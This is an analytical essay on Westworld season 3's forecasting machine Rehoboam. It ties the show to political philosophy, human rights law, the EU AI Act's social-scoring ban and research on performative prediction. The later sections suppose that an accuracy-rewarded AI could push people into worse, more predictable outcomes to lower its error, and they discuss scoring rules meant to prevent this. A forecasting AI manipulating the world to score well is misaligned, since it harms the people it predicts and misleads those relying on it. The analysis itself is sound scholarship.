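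Joseph de Maistre, a Savoyard monarchist who wrote against the French Revolution, feared that society would fall apart once the religious and political ties between people loosened. He held that a reaction should always equal the action that provoked it. He also said that a counterrevolution should be the opposite of a revolution, meaning a return to stability, rather than a revolution in the other direction. Barría-Rodríguez thinks Serac resembles de Maistre because Serac studies the laws behind people's destructive behavior in order to stop it.

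The second half of the paper turns to the American founders. The historian Richard Hofstadter described them as distrusting ordinary people and wanting a constitution that would set interest against interest and faction against faction in "a harmonious system of mutual frustration." Barría-Rodríguez sees the same design in how Rico is used to send outliers after other outliers, which Solomon calls an elegant solution. The comparison fits Rico but not Serac, because the founders divided power so that no one could hold all of it, and nothing in the season checks Serac until the finale.

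In the paper, Barría-Rodríguez also asks what a defender of Rehoboam could say to the people it holds back. He says that half of humanity received no bad news when Dolores released the profiles. These people weren't failures, and Rehoboam had planned no childless life or reconditioning for them. He then asks whether the failures and agitators have a right to destroy a system in which they play only a marginal part. He means the question to be uncomfortable, and it is, because the people with good profiles will also suffer if the system falls. But if half of humanity received no bad news, the other half presumably did, which makes it hard to call them marginal.

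Rehoboam departs from conservatism in several ways. The largest, which Barría-Rodríguez himself notes, is that Serac uses it to design a social order from above. Conservatives since Burke have denied that anyone can do this, because knowledge is scattered among all the people in a society. The English philosopher Roger Scruton attacked what he called the planning fallacy, the belief that a society can advance towards its goals by following a common plan under a central authority.

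Barría-Rodríguez thinks Rehoboam only partly fits Scruton's description, because it works in secret and so never becomes a central authority in practice. This isn't convincing, because Serac alone has one plan for everybody and gives orders to presidents, and hiding an authority doesn't make it less central. Serac could more plausibly reply that Rehoboam has gathered the scattered knowledge in its records on everyone, so Scruton's objection would apply to human planners but not to Rehoboam. But those records contain only what people did with the choices they had, not what they would have done with the opportunities Rehoboam kept from them.

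The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott, whom Barría-Rodríguez quotes in support, also fits Serac badly. In the quoted passage, Oakeshott praises rule that imposes order without directing what people undertake, but Rehoboam works mainly by directing it. De Maistre is an awkward match because he thought that order came from God and hereditary kings, while Serac starts from his brother's conviction that there is no God. Barría-Rodríguez more plausibly compares Serac with Klemens von Metternich, the Austrian statesman who built a stable European order after Napoleon. Metternich opposed revolution because he thought it disastrous, whereas Burke thought it immoral.

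Throughout the paper, Barría-Rodríguez describes Serac's outlook as paternalism, which means restricting people's choices, without their consent, for their own good. The word fits Dempsey's advertised aim better than Serac's. It is paternalism to keep someone from a job because you think they would be unhappy in it, but Serac keeps people from jobs, and puts some of them in cold storage, for the good of everybody else. That counts as paternalism only if humanity as a whole is treated as the person he is protecting.

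Barría-Rodríguez thinks the real ruler most like Serac is Lee Kuan Yew, the first prime minister of Singapore. Lee said in 1986 that his country would not have progressed if the government hadn't intervened in very personal matters, including who people's neighbors were and how they spat. "We decide what is right," he added. Unlike Serac, Lee said this openly, and Singaporeans knew who was deciding.

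### Hobbes and the ruler nobody knows

Barría-Rodríguez calls Rehoboam a universal absolute state in the sense used by Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who gave the classic argument for trading freedom for safety. On this reading, Rehoboam protects human beings from themselves.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes imagines life without a common power. Anyone can kill anyone else, so everyone has reason to fear the others and strike first, and the result is a war of all against all. To escape it, people agree with one another to give up their right to govern themselves and authorize a sovereign to act for all of them. Hobbes writes that "the end of obedience is protection," so they owe the sovereign almost complete obedience, but only as long as it can protect them.

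Serac can build on Hobbes's argument that individuals need a sovereign to protect them from each other. Hobbes noticed that sovereigns themselves have no common power above them and face each other armed, like gladiators. This didn't greatly trouble him, because he thought their subjects could still work and prosper. Subjects can't count on that when a weapon can destroy Paris in an instant. If fear of death is a good reason to set up a sovereign over individuals, it now seems a good reason to set one up over states, and Rehoboam fills that role.

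The first problem is that nobody authorized Rehoboam to rule. Nobody could have, because people think the machine is a planning tool, and they can't hand over their right of self-government to something they don't know is ruling them. Hobbes allows a conqueror to become a sovereign, but he says the conqueror's right comes from the promise the defeated people make, not from the victory. He also thinks that someone who lives openly under a government's protection has silently consented to it, but the people of 2058 haven't consented to Rehoboam in this way because they believe they are living under their own governments.

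Hobbes also insists that a law isn't a law until the people who must obey it can know it. Rehoboam has no laws in this sense. It keeps Caleb from getting better jobs without telling him to stay out of them, so he has nothing to obey or disobey. Although Hobbes favored strong authority, he expected the sovereign to leave people free to choose "their own diet, their own trade of life", but Rehoboam takes over their choice of trade.

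Barría-Rodríguez compares Serac's subjects to slaves as Hobbes describes them, whose lives depend on a master's will and who can expect punishment for the slightest disobedience. This comparison damages Serac's case more than it helps, because Hobbes says elsewhere in *Leviathan* that captives who have promised nothing have no obligation. They may justly break out of their prison and even kill their master.

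So Hobbes would not necessarily condemn Serac. Hobbes thinks that where there is no agreement, everyone may do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive, and Serac could claim that permission. But everyone he controls has it too, so Hobbes can't give Serac what he most needs, a reason why Caleb and Dolores would be wrong to resist.

### Acts that are right only in secret

Serac is defending a ruler nobody has agreed to, so he needs a moral theory that doesn't require agreement. The obvious candidate is utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, counting everyone equally. A leading utilitarian also argued that some acts are right only if no one finds out about them.

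Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher at Cambridge, reached this conclusion in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He argued that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, some of which occur only if other people learn of it. They may lose trust, or copy the act in situations where it does harm. Secrecy prevents these consequences, so an act that would be wrong in public may be right "if it can be done with comparative secrecy". Sidgwick saw that the public might misuse this doctrine too, and he accepted that it "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

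Serac believes that steering people's lives prevents collapse if they don't know about it and causes collapse if they do. A utilitarian who agrees has to conclude that the steering is right while it is hidden and would be wrong in the open. On this view, it is no objection that the policy couldn't survive being made public, although Kant thought such a failure showed that a policy was unjust.

Many philosophers find Sidgwick's conclusion repellent. Bernard Williams called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, because it suggested an elite that understands the real reasons for its rules and governs a population that doesn't. Serac in his villa looks very much like a member of the elite Williams feared.

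Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They distinguish whether an act is right from whether it is right to praise or recommend it in public. The answers can differ because praising and recommending are also acts, with their own consequences. This distinction also lets them explain the revulsion that Williams felt. Because secrecy usually does harm, a utilitarian should want people to have a strong general dislike of secret morality, even if the occasional secret act is right.

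Singer's own writing on charity contains a milder example of the same thing. He thinks people in rich countries ought to give away a great deal, but in *The Life You Can Save* (2009) he proposes a much lower public standard, because a very demanding one might put people off and raise less money. Few readers would call this sinister, partly because he explains what he is doing in the book.

Lazari-Radek and Singer show that, if utilitarianism is true, secrecy alone can't make an act wrong. This falls far short of justifying Rehoboam, because they don't show that any particular secret is worth keeping, and a secret ruler has unusually poor means of judging whether his is. No outside expert can point out a mistake in Serac's projections, and he kills the partner who objects. A utilitarian in his position should trust his forecasts less than he would if others could test them.

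Sidgwick's reasoning also requires a realistic estimate of how long the secret will last. Serac's secret depends on his staff in Mexico, on thousands of people in storage whose families believe them dead or missing, and on the memories of reconditioned men like Caleb. Suppose the chance of exposure is only 2 percent a year. The cumulative chance is then about 32 percent over nineteen years and 64 percent over fifty. If exposure would lead to humanity's end, as Serac believes, he has to count this risk against his plan, and he created it himself by building a system that is safe only while it is secret.

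## Dolores's case that the plan is a cage

Dolores objects to what the plan does to the people living under it. She makes her case to Caleb in a diner and then on a pier, in two scenes that ComingSoon recaps under the heading "In a Cage". She tells him that other people have decided what he may become and have put him in a loop much like her own. She never really answers Serac's argument about extinction. Critics of the system add that it sacrifices the people it expects to fail and violates their rights. Another objection, from political philosophy, is that Serac can't justify the plan to the people it governs because he can't tell them about it.

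### Humans in loops

The show's makers, like Dolores, compare humans to hosts. According to Showbiz Cheat Sheet, Lisa Joy told Variety that the season's humans are "a lot like hosts", living on small loops and following narratives they may not fully control. Caleb, for example, wakes in the same bed, follows the same morning routine, goes to the same job and then visits his mother. Bundel notes that petty crime is the closest he gets to variety.

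Dolores recognizes the pattern from her own years as the rancher's daughter. When the profiles go out in the fifth episode, a host describes the humans as coming off their loops. The Ringer attributes the line to Bernard and The Spool attributes it to Dolores, both of whom have already come off their own loops.

The parallel fails because the loops work differently. A host is limited by code that controls what it can notice and remember, while Rehoboam mostly acts on a person's circumstances. When an employer turns Caleb down, he still wants the job, and he can still refuse the worst offers on Rico or stop to help a bleeding stranger. He also knows that something is wrong. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 3 Review* compares him to a character written for the park, except that he knows he is in a rut and that no test score will get him out of it.

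Two things in the season come closer to code. One is the Drip, an implant in the roof of the mouth that adjusts a person's adrenaline and hormones. The Ringer compares it to the controls that let park staff raise a host's sensitivity to pain or stop it from moving. But the men who hijack Caleb's Drip are criminals looking for Dolores, and they have no interest in the course of his life. The other is reconditioning, which altered Caleb's memory much as Delos altered Dolores's. The parallel is nearly exact for him but much looser for the billions of people Serac never sent to Mexico for reconditioning.

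This makes Dolores's objection weaker in one way and stronger in another. Caleb has kept his own wishes, a freedom she didn't have for thirty years. But unlike Hector, the bandit in the park who pursues an empty safe, Caleb has had to spend years applying for jobs he could never get, with every reason to think the failure was his.

A defender of Rehoboam could reply that every society limits people's opportunities. Exams, credit checks and family money shape people's lives in 2020 too. In dialogue quoted in SlashFilm's *What Happened This Week On 'Westworld' Season 3*, Dolores partly concedes this when she tells Caleb only that a man like him "might've had a chance" before the system.

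But it matters whether employers make their own decisions or all follow the same system. Suppose that twenty employers each have an 80 percent chance of turning Caleb down. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty reject him is about 1 percent. If they all consult Rehoboam and accept its answer, the chance is 80 percent. An applicant rejected by one unfair employer can usually try another, but that doesn't help when every employer follows Rehoboam.

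CBR raises a harder problem for Dolores. Her suffering in the park came from the role its operators assigned her, not from her own nature. Caleb's predicted suicide might come from a society that has given up on him, but it might also come from something in him, and in that case destroying the machine won't save him. Liam Dempsey Jr. makes a crueler version of this argument on the beach in the fifth episode. He calls Ash a criminal for life and tells her, "The system isn't the prison. You are." Ash shoots him and remarks that she does have a choice after all, though shooting him does little to refute what he said about her.

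Preston (2020), in *I Think Maybe I Just Hate 'Westworld' Now*, describes an outlier as someone "capable of true agency". If only outliers have it, then everyone else already resembles a host, and Dolores's parallel is true. But someone can be predictable and still choose. A woman who always returns lost wallets is easy to forecast, yet we would still hold her responsible for returning them. It is fair to call Rehoboam's plan a cage because it takes away most people's range of choices.

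### The people the plan writes off

Amandine Faucheux makes the most severe charge against Rehoboam in *Review of WESTWORLD, Seasons 2-3*. She says the season is set in a world where technology serves "a eugenic population control system to maximize labor". She reads the hosts and humans as victims of the same kind of system, which offers an illusion of freedom while it takes away their will. The illusion is the Wild West in the park, and in the outside world it is meritocracy, the belief that people rise by talent and effort.

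Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Faucheux has some evidence for using the word, since Rehoboam refuses to let Caleb and other outliers have children. Dempsey Sr. seems to see the project the same way. According to Collider, he tells Serac that he "can't geld humankind". Collider itself calls Serac "basically a Nazi". The comparison has some basis, because Caleb's mother and Serac's brother both had schizophrenia, one of the conditions for which Germany's sterilization law of 1933 allowed the state to sterilize people by force.

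Still, "eugenic" describes what Rehoboam does to Caleb better than it describes Serac's motive. The season shows no forced sterilization, and Serac wants people he can predict rather than people with better heredity. According to Signal Horizon's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5, Genre, Recap and Review*, he blames radiation, which is not an inherited cause, for making his brother more impulsive.

There is less evidence for the second half of the charge, about maximizing labor. Serac talks about order and survival, and the partner who cared about profit is dead. Sebastián-Martín (2021), in *Subverting or Reasserting?*, gives a more convincing account of the role of class. He argues that the "social peace" Rehoboam maintains is the existing social hierarchy, and that the machine lets each person rise only as far as society as a whole can tolerate. This explains why Liam Jr. can inherit a company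 he doesn't understand while Caleb can't get an ordinary promotion.

The fourth episode is quite funny about how little separates the two men. Dolores takes Caleb to buy a suit and teaches him to pass as rich. As Fanbase Press describes the lesson, he has to believe he can do no wrong and that poorer people exist to serve him. He also mustn't follow up on a request, because a rich man assumes somebody has already carried it out. The lesson works well enough for them to steal Liam's fortune. Caleb, a construction worker, learns the part quickly, so Rehoboam probably isn't keeping him out of that life for lack of talent.

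On the subway, Caleb explains class through a story about catching rats in the army. The rats soon died in a bucket with very little water, but swam for hours when there was enough water to give them hope. Collider interprets this to mean that Rehoboam needs the people it expects to fail to keep believing they might succeed, because otherwise they would stop working. This is the best support for Faucheux's point about labor, although it rests on one man's metaphor. According to Signal Horizon, Caleb tells Liam that he would rather live in chaos than in a world Liam controls.

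A defender of the plan has two decent replies. First, the poor suffer most from hunger and crime, so if Solomon is right that both have fallen, the poor have gained the most. Second, opportunities are scarce, so if two people apply for one training place, it makes some sense to give it to the one who is likely to be alive in twenty years.

Neither reply addresses how Rehoboam chooses whose lives to restrict. Caleb's mother fell ill and abandoned him, and then a war damaged him. Rehoboam counts all of this against him, so the same events harm him twice. Scarcity can't explain the advice against marriage either, since his marrying wouldn't stop anyone else from doing so. A system that can foresee a suicide ten years ahead could also spend those ten years trying to prevent it. Caleb does get some help, including a veterans' program that lets him talk to an imitation of his dead friend Francis,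 but he finds no use for it.

### Rights, and the law on scoring people

Rights are meant to protect people from this kind of bargain, in which some lose so that others can be safe. In *International Law and Popular Culture Symposium* (2021), Sarah Zarmsky, then a doctoral candidate in human rights law at the University of Essex, compares Rehoboam with the main human rights texts and finds that it violates several of them.

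Zarmsky begins with privacy. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids arbitrary interference with it. Processing personal data is arbitrary without people's free and informed consent or some other legitimate basis in law, and Incite has neither. She infers from the violence after the release that people had no idea anyone was using their data. That goes a little too far, because Caleb tells Dolores that everyone knows companies collect it. He didn't know, though, that Incite was using his data to decide which jobs he could have. That is enough for Zarmsky's argument, since someone who agrees to the collection of data hasn't agreed to everything a company might later do with it.

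Her second complaint is discrimination. Human rights law forbids treating people worse because of their social origin, birth or similar status. Zarmsky argues that predictive software tends to do this because it assesses individuals by correlations found in groups, which leaves out what a particular person may choose. Her third complaint is about personal identity. Article 22 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) protects the free development of personality, and Zarmsky thinks people can't develop freely when a forecast determines what they may try. Dolores tells Caleb something very similar on the pier.

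Zarmsky also considers the defense that Serac had a legitimate aim, saving humanity, but she doubts that a human rights court would accept anything so vague. A good lawyer could cite a more specific and equally worthy aim, such as preventing nuclear war. Serac would have more trouble showing that any law authorized him.

Since Zarmsky wrote, the European Union has prohibited some of what Rehoboam does. Article 5 of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans the sale or use of AI for social scoring, meaning rating people over time on their behavior or their known or predicted characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of their lives or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. Caleb's profile would break this rule in both ways. He had lost his mother and done nothing wrong, yet a conversation in a diner when he was eight helps to keep him out of work as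 an adult.

Article 5 also bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime, if the prediction rests solely on profiling or a personality assessment. Police may still use AI to support a human judgment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and remain in force in October 2026. Companies that break them risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

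The ban on crime prediction would probably not cover the worst thing Serac does. He locks up all the outliers because he can't tell which one is dangerous, not because Rehoboam has forecast a crime by each of them. In Collider's account, he tells Dempsey, "Somewhere in this group is an agitator who will destroy the world." The much older prohibition on arbitrary detention, in Article 9 of the Covenant, covers this better than any rule about software.

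A defender of Rehoboam should probably start with the exception for emergencies in human rights law. Article 4 of the Covenant lets a state suspend many rights, including privacy, when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, and Serac believes that one threatens the whole species. But the state may do only what the situation strictly requires, and it must officially proclaim the emergency, which Serac can't do without revealing his secret.

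### A policy nobody could announce

Immanuel Kant thought this kind of secrecy was itself a sign of injustice. In an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he proposed what philosophers now call the publicity test. Under this test, an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would make everyone resist and so defeat the action's purpose. Kant reasoned that everyone would resist only if the principle threatened everyone with injustice.

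One of his examples fits Serac closely. A state plans to attack a neighbor that has done nothing wrong but is growing strong enough to be dangerous. If the state announced this policy, the neighbor would find allies or strike first, so the policy works only in secret. Serac uses the same reasoning to remove outliers before they have done anything.

If Serac announced his policy, he would have to tell people that he closes careers to them based on forecasts they can't see, and that he locks up anyone he can't forecast. He believes the plan couldn't survive this disclosure, so he can't claim to pass the test and can only deny that failing it matters.

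His defender might say that people resist good policies too. In 1904, crowds in Rio de Janeiro rioted against compulsory smallpox vaccination, and the government suspended it, although the vaccine saved lives. This is a real difficulty for Kant, because the resistance came largely from fear and distrust. But the government had announced the policy, so people could change their minds about it, and many got vaccinated when a severe epidemic struck in 1908. People can't reconsider Rehoboam's plan in this way because they don't know about it.

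The defender can also point to secrets that nearly everyone accepts, such as undercover police work and surprise inspections. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson require that the decision to keep such secrets be open to public debate. A city can announce that it uses plainclothes officers without saying where they are. Serac never asked anyone to accept some secret planning in return for safety from nuclear war.

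Kant's publicity test counts against Dolores as well as Serac. Kant applied it to rebellion and concluded that rebels act unjustly because they have to hide their plans, while a head of state can announce that he will punish rebels without defeating his own purpose. Dolores hides her plans from everyone, including Caleb for much of the season. But Serac can't claim the protection Kant gives to a head of state, because he can't announce that he is one.

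Kant also saw that passing the test doesn't make a policy just, because someone with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide what he is doing. And a utilitarian who accepts Sidgwick's defense of secret morality won't mind that Serac fails the test. To answer that utilitarian, Dolores needs to explain what is wrong with Serac's rule even when it goes well.

### The kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that you can be unfree even if nobody interferes with you. Many people define freedom as the absence of interference. Pettit's counterexample is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master allows it, and the master could change his mind tomorrow. Pettit calls this condition domination, which means living under someone's power to interfere in your choices arbitrarily, without having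 to respect your interests or your opinion of them.

This extends Dolores's case to the people Barría-Rodríguez had in mind, whose profiles contained no bad news. A surgeon with an excellent profile, for example, might have got the training she wanted because Rehoboam approved of her. Nobody has interfered with her. But if her forecast changed, her career could end, and she would have nobody to appeal to and wouldn't know there was a decision to appeal. On Pettit's account, she is as unfree as Caleb, although she has been much luckier.

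Pettit counts manipulation behind the scenes as a form of domination, so people can be dominated without knowing it. The slave knows his master and may flatter him to stay on his good side. The surgeon has never heard of Serac, so she doesn't have to flatter him, but she also can't resist him.

Pettit doesn't object to government itself. Taxes and speed limits interfere with people too, but they don't dominate anyone if the people subject to them share control over them and can contest them. So his argument doesn't rule out every version of Rehoboam. Unlike Incite's machine, one that forecast wars and advised an elected government, with courts to hear complaints, might limit people a good deal without dominating them.

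Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think Pettit makes too much of power that nobody uses. They argue that power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that someone might actually use it, so a slave whose kind master is certain never to interfere loses little. This objection is somewhat persuasive for real masters who are reliably kind. It doesn't help much in defending Serac, who interferes with people all over the world every day and has already killed one man for trying to stop him.

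### The killing of Liam Dempsey Sr.

According to Collider, Dempsey himself used the machine to steer events for his own profit until the Seracs locked him out. But when he came across the outliers' cells and Serac said he was trying to help these people, Dempsey replied that Serac was trying to change and control them.

The two men continue the argument in a car, and Dempsey says he will tell the public. Film Inquiry says he threatens to withdraw his money instead, but this probably confuses the scene with his much earlier threat to pull out. Collider, Signal Horizon and The Ringer all say he tries to stop Serac by going public. By then the Seracs could make money from the markets whenever they liked, so losing Dempsey's money would hardly have been a motive for murder.

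Serac answers that he has looked at every future in which Dempsey speaks out, and that each one ends in human extinction. Den of Geek is therefore right that the episode contains such a forecast, though Serac is the only source for it. Dempsey, unimpressed, replies that he has looked at the future too and knows that Serac won't stop him. Serac then leads him to the wreck of Dempsey's own plane, beats his head against it and drags him into the fire.

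Many people would forgive Serac for killing one man to save everyone if the forecast was correct. But if it was wrong, he killed the man to keep a secret. He can't tell which by examining his conscience, because he would feel equally justified either way. Once he believes that humanity can't survive without his plan, he will see anyone who threatens the plan as a threat to humanity, even someone who honestly thinks he has made a mistake. He can then start protecting himself while sincerely believing that he is protecting humanity.

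Serac's treatment of his brother makes the killing look worse. He had used Jean-Mi's plan to kill Dempsey as his excuse for locking Jean-Mi up, but in the car he explains that the plan came from the same forecast. Then he kills Dempsey himself, at a moment when Rehoboam can't predict what he will do. Nobody can send him to Mexico for this, though by his own standards he has behaved like an outlier.

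Serac seems to have killed Dempsey more to protect Rehoboam than himself. He was already extremely rich, and by the finale he lets the machine dictate even what he says. But the people living under Rehoboam are no better off for that, since a man who will sacrifice himself for a machine is unlikely to hesitate to sacrifice them.

If Dempsey had been able to take the projections to a court or a parliamentary committee, other people could have checked them. They would have had the same reason as Serac to keep quiet if they found that the danger was real. Otherwise, Dempsey would have lived and the outliers might have gone home. Instead, Dempsey's son inherited the company, and Serac locked him out of the system too.

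## Whether Rehoboam foresees lives or makes its forecasts true

Serac needs Rehoboam's forecasts to be correct, since he imprisons and kills people based on them. When Dolores shows Caleb the forecast of his suicide, in dialogue that SlashFilm quotes, she says that nobody will invest in a man who is going to kill himself, but that "by not investing, they ensure the outcome." So she expects the forecast to come true, but complains that the people who act on it will have helped cause his death.

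"Ensure" is too strong a word. Plenty of people in dead-end jobs never attempt suicide, and Caleb's danger doesn't come only from his work. Doux Reviews (2020) points out that he already has real suicidal thoughts, which explain the dark ocean waves in his flashbacks, so Rehoboam has found something true about him. Dolores can fairly say only that closing careers to Caleb makes an existing risk worse, though how much worse remains a question.

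She also tells him that he will never be more than "a construction worker or a petty criminal", because the system won't let him. He is both when the season starts, and the Rico jobs that make him a criminal come from the same system. The forecast could therefore be producing the life it describes.

### From a failing bank to performative prediction

MEAWW's *'Westworld' Season 3 Episode 3* (2020) calls Caleb's situation a self-fulfilling prophecy. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term in a 1948 essay of that name to describe a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In his best-known example, a rumor spreads in 1932 that a healthy bank is about to fail. The depositors try to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

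Another of Merton's examples is closer to Caleb's life. Many white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. With so many other jobs closed to them, some Black workers took strikers' jobs, and the unionists treated this as proof they had been right. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because someone who makes a false prediction of this kind can always cite what happened afterwards as evidence for it.

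Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, and nobody in the season knows whether Caleb's forecast was. A broader idea from computer science doesn't require this. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict, usually because somebody bases a decision on it. In their example, a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The forecast is performative even if the borrower was already a bad risk, because it changed the odds of default.

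Ordinary machine learning looks for the rule that makes the smallest errors on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data with D(a), the mix of people and outcomes that results when everyone acts on prediction rule a. This lets them ask how well some other rule, b, would do in the world that a has created. They write the answer as:

DPR(a, b) = E[ℓ(Z; b)], where Z comes from D(a)

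Z is one person's record, including how things turned out, ℓ is the penalty for a bad prediction, and E is the average over everyone. There are then two things a good rule might be:

- A rule s is stable if DPR(s, s) ≤ DPR(s, b) for every rule b.
- A rule o is optimal if DPR(o, o) ≤ DPR(b, b) for every rule b.

A stable rule is the best one for the world it has created, so retraining it on data from that world would change nothing. Finding the optimal rule requires comparing how well each rule does in the world it would create, including worlds that never came about.

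Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin that moves a little towards the side forecast as more likely. If both numbers in their formula are 0.2, the stable forecast for a coin biased towards heads is 75 percent, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 83 percent, although the coin then lands heads only 77 percent of the time. This exaggerated forecast has a lower average squared error, 0.1833 instead of 0.1875, because it makes the coin's result less uncertain. So a forecaster can get a better score by saying something untrue, if saying it makes the world easier to predict.

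### Two accurate forecasts for one man

The season gives no probabilities for Caleb, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose his risk of suicide is 0.1 if good jobs are open to him and 0.6 if they are not. Employers consult Rehoboam and turn him down if its forecast is above 0.5.

If Rehoboam forecasts that Caleb's risk of death is 0.1, employers hire him and his risk is 0.1. If it forecasts 0.6, they turn him down and his risk is 0.6. Among 100 men like him, about 10 would die in the first case and about 60 in the second, so an auditor who compared the forecasts with the deaths would find them accurate in either case. Accuracy therefore can't show which life was really Caleb's, because he would have had whichever one Rehoboam predicted.

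The example also helps answer CBR's question of whether his suicide would result from society having written him off. His risk is 0.1 when employers treat him well and 0.6 when they don't, so their treatment adds 0.5. Dolores is right if the real gap is anything like this large. If the risks were 0.55 and 0.6, Serac could fairly say that Rehoboam had simply identified a man who was already in trouble.

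To test whether Rehoboam makes its forecasts true, someone would have to give good jobs to some of the men with bad forecasts and see how many died. MEAWW makes a similar point by comparing Rehoboam with DAISY, a program that recommends art. DAISY's developers made it treat its own predictions as uncertain, so it sometimes shows people art outside their known tastes and learns from the result. No employer takes a similar chance on Caleb, so Rehoboam never learns how he would have done in a good job.

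Rehoboam has a simulated copy of the world in which it could give Caleb a good job, but this doesn't help Serac much. If Rehoboam has run that simulation, it has forecasts for Caleb with and without the job and has put him in the worse life anyway. If it hasn't, it can't tell how much of his decline it is causing.

Something similar could happen in a hospital. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. Its doctors use a model to predict who will survive for six months, and they treat only the patients with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will usually die sooner. But those tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the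 patients it could have helped most.

The patients with fast-growing tumors now die even sooner, so the model gets better at separating those who will survive from those who won't, even though using it has harmed patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated a range of ordinary treatment effects and found that this can happen without extreme assumptions. They also proved that if a model's predicted risks match the real ones both before and after doctors start using it, the model is useless for choosing treatments, because using it has changed nothing.

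### Rewarding a machine for accuracy

So far, the machine in the example has had no reason to favor one forecast over the other. Suppose its builders reward it for accuracy, as builders of forecasting systems usually do, and measure accuracy by squared error. Caleb's outcome counts as 1 if he kills himself and 0 if he doesn't. If his risk is p and the forecast is also p, the squared error is (1−p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1−p. The average is p(1−p), which is highest when p is 0.5 and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes certain.

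| Invented case | Forecast and actual risk | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs open | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Jobs closed | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Jobs closed, with worse effects | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

With the original numbers, the machine has a lower forecast error if it leaves the jobs open. But suppose being shut out of work raises Caleb's risk further, to 0.95. Then the machine gets a lower error by forecasting 0.95 and letting employers close the jobs, because a man who is nearly certain to die is easier to predict than one who will probably live. The same is true whenever his risk if shut out is above 0.9. The machine would do this without being told to harm Caleb, because its reward gives no weight to whether he lives.

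*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a case like Merton's bank. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for how readers react, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each turn out to be correct. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 percent, so a reward for accuracy gives the AI no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank.

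The usual way to get honest forecasts is a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Proper scoring rules assume that the forecast can't affect the outcome. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) shows that when forecasts do affect outcomes, these rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem for yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues find that, if the forecaster's influence is limited, rules for yes-or-no questions can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as you like. They prove that this is impossible in general when there are more than two outcomes. Rehoboam's profiles cover work, marriage, children and death, so its builders would have faced the harder problem of forecasting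 more than two outcomes.

The season doesn't reveal what Rehoboam's builders rewarded it for. Serac talks about survival, and a machine rewarded only for survival might keep Caleb out of jobs for some other reason, or not do so at all. But Rehoboam's treatment of outliers is what you would expect if its reward depended largely on accuracy. Suppose 95 of 100 people each have a 5 percent chance of doing something disruptive, and the other five each have a 50 percent chance. If Rehoboam forecasts exactly those chances, its average squared error is about 0.058. If Serac puts the five in cold storage, the error falls about 18 percent, to 0.0475, even though Rehoboam predicts the remaining 95 no better than before.

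This casts some doubt on Solomon's projections, which Serac took as proof that outliers cause collapse. Outliers may cause collapse, but a forecasting machine would also look more successful once the people it kept getting wrong were gone, whether or not they were dangerous.

### When a good forecast fails

The Ringer compares Caleb's position with *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for murders they haven't committed yet. The comparison is useful mostly as a contrast, because the police in the film make a forecast fail by preventing the murder, while employers who act on the forecast about Caleb make it more likely to come true.

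Useful predictions often turn out wrong because people act on them. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread widely. The government takes drastic action, the disease doesn't spread, and the forecast then looks like a mistake. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn against judging medical models by whether they stay accurate, because falling accuracy can be a sign that patients are getting the right treatment.

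Serac's forecast of human extinction works like the disease forecast. If he prevents the extinction, the outcome is the same as if the forecast had been wrong from the start. So he can count humanity's survival as evidence for Rehoboam, just as he could have counted Caleb's death, but neither would be strong evidence.

Suppose instead that Incite used its forecasts to help people. With the same invented risks, a counselor contacts any man whose forecast is above 0.5, which lowers his risk from 0.6 to 0.1. Rehoboam then can't give any forecast that will turn out to be correct. If it forecasts 0.6, the man gets help and his risk is 0.1. If it forecasts 0.1, nobody contacts him and his risk is 0.6.

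*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can get around this by choosing its forecasts partly at random. Rehoboam could forecast a 0.5 probability of death for about 80 men out of 100 and 0.51 for the other 20. The 80 get no help and about 48 of them die, while the 20 get help and about two die. That makes about 50 deaths, almost exactly what the forecasts imply on average. If Rehoboam had instead forecast 0.6 for all 100 men, counselors would have contacted every one of them and about 10 would have died, far fewer than the 60 forecast.

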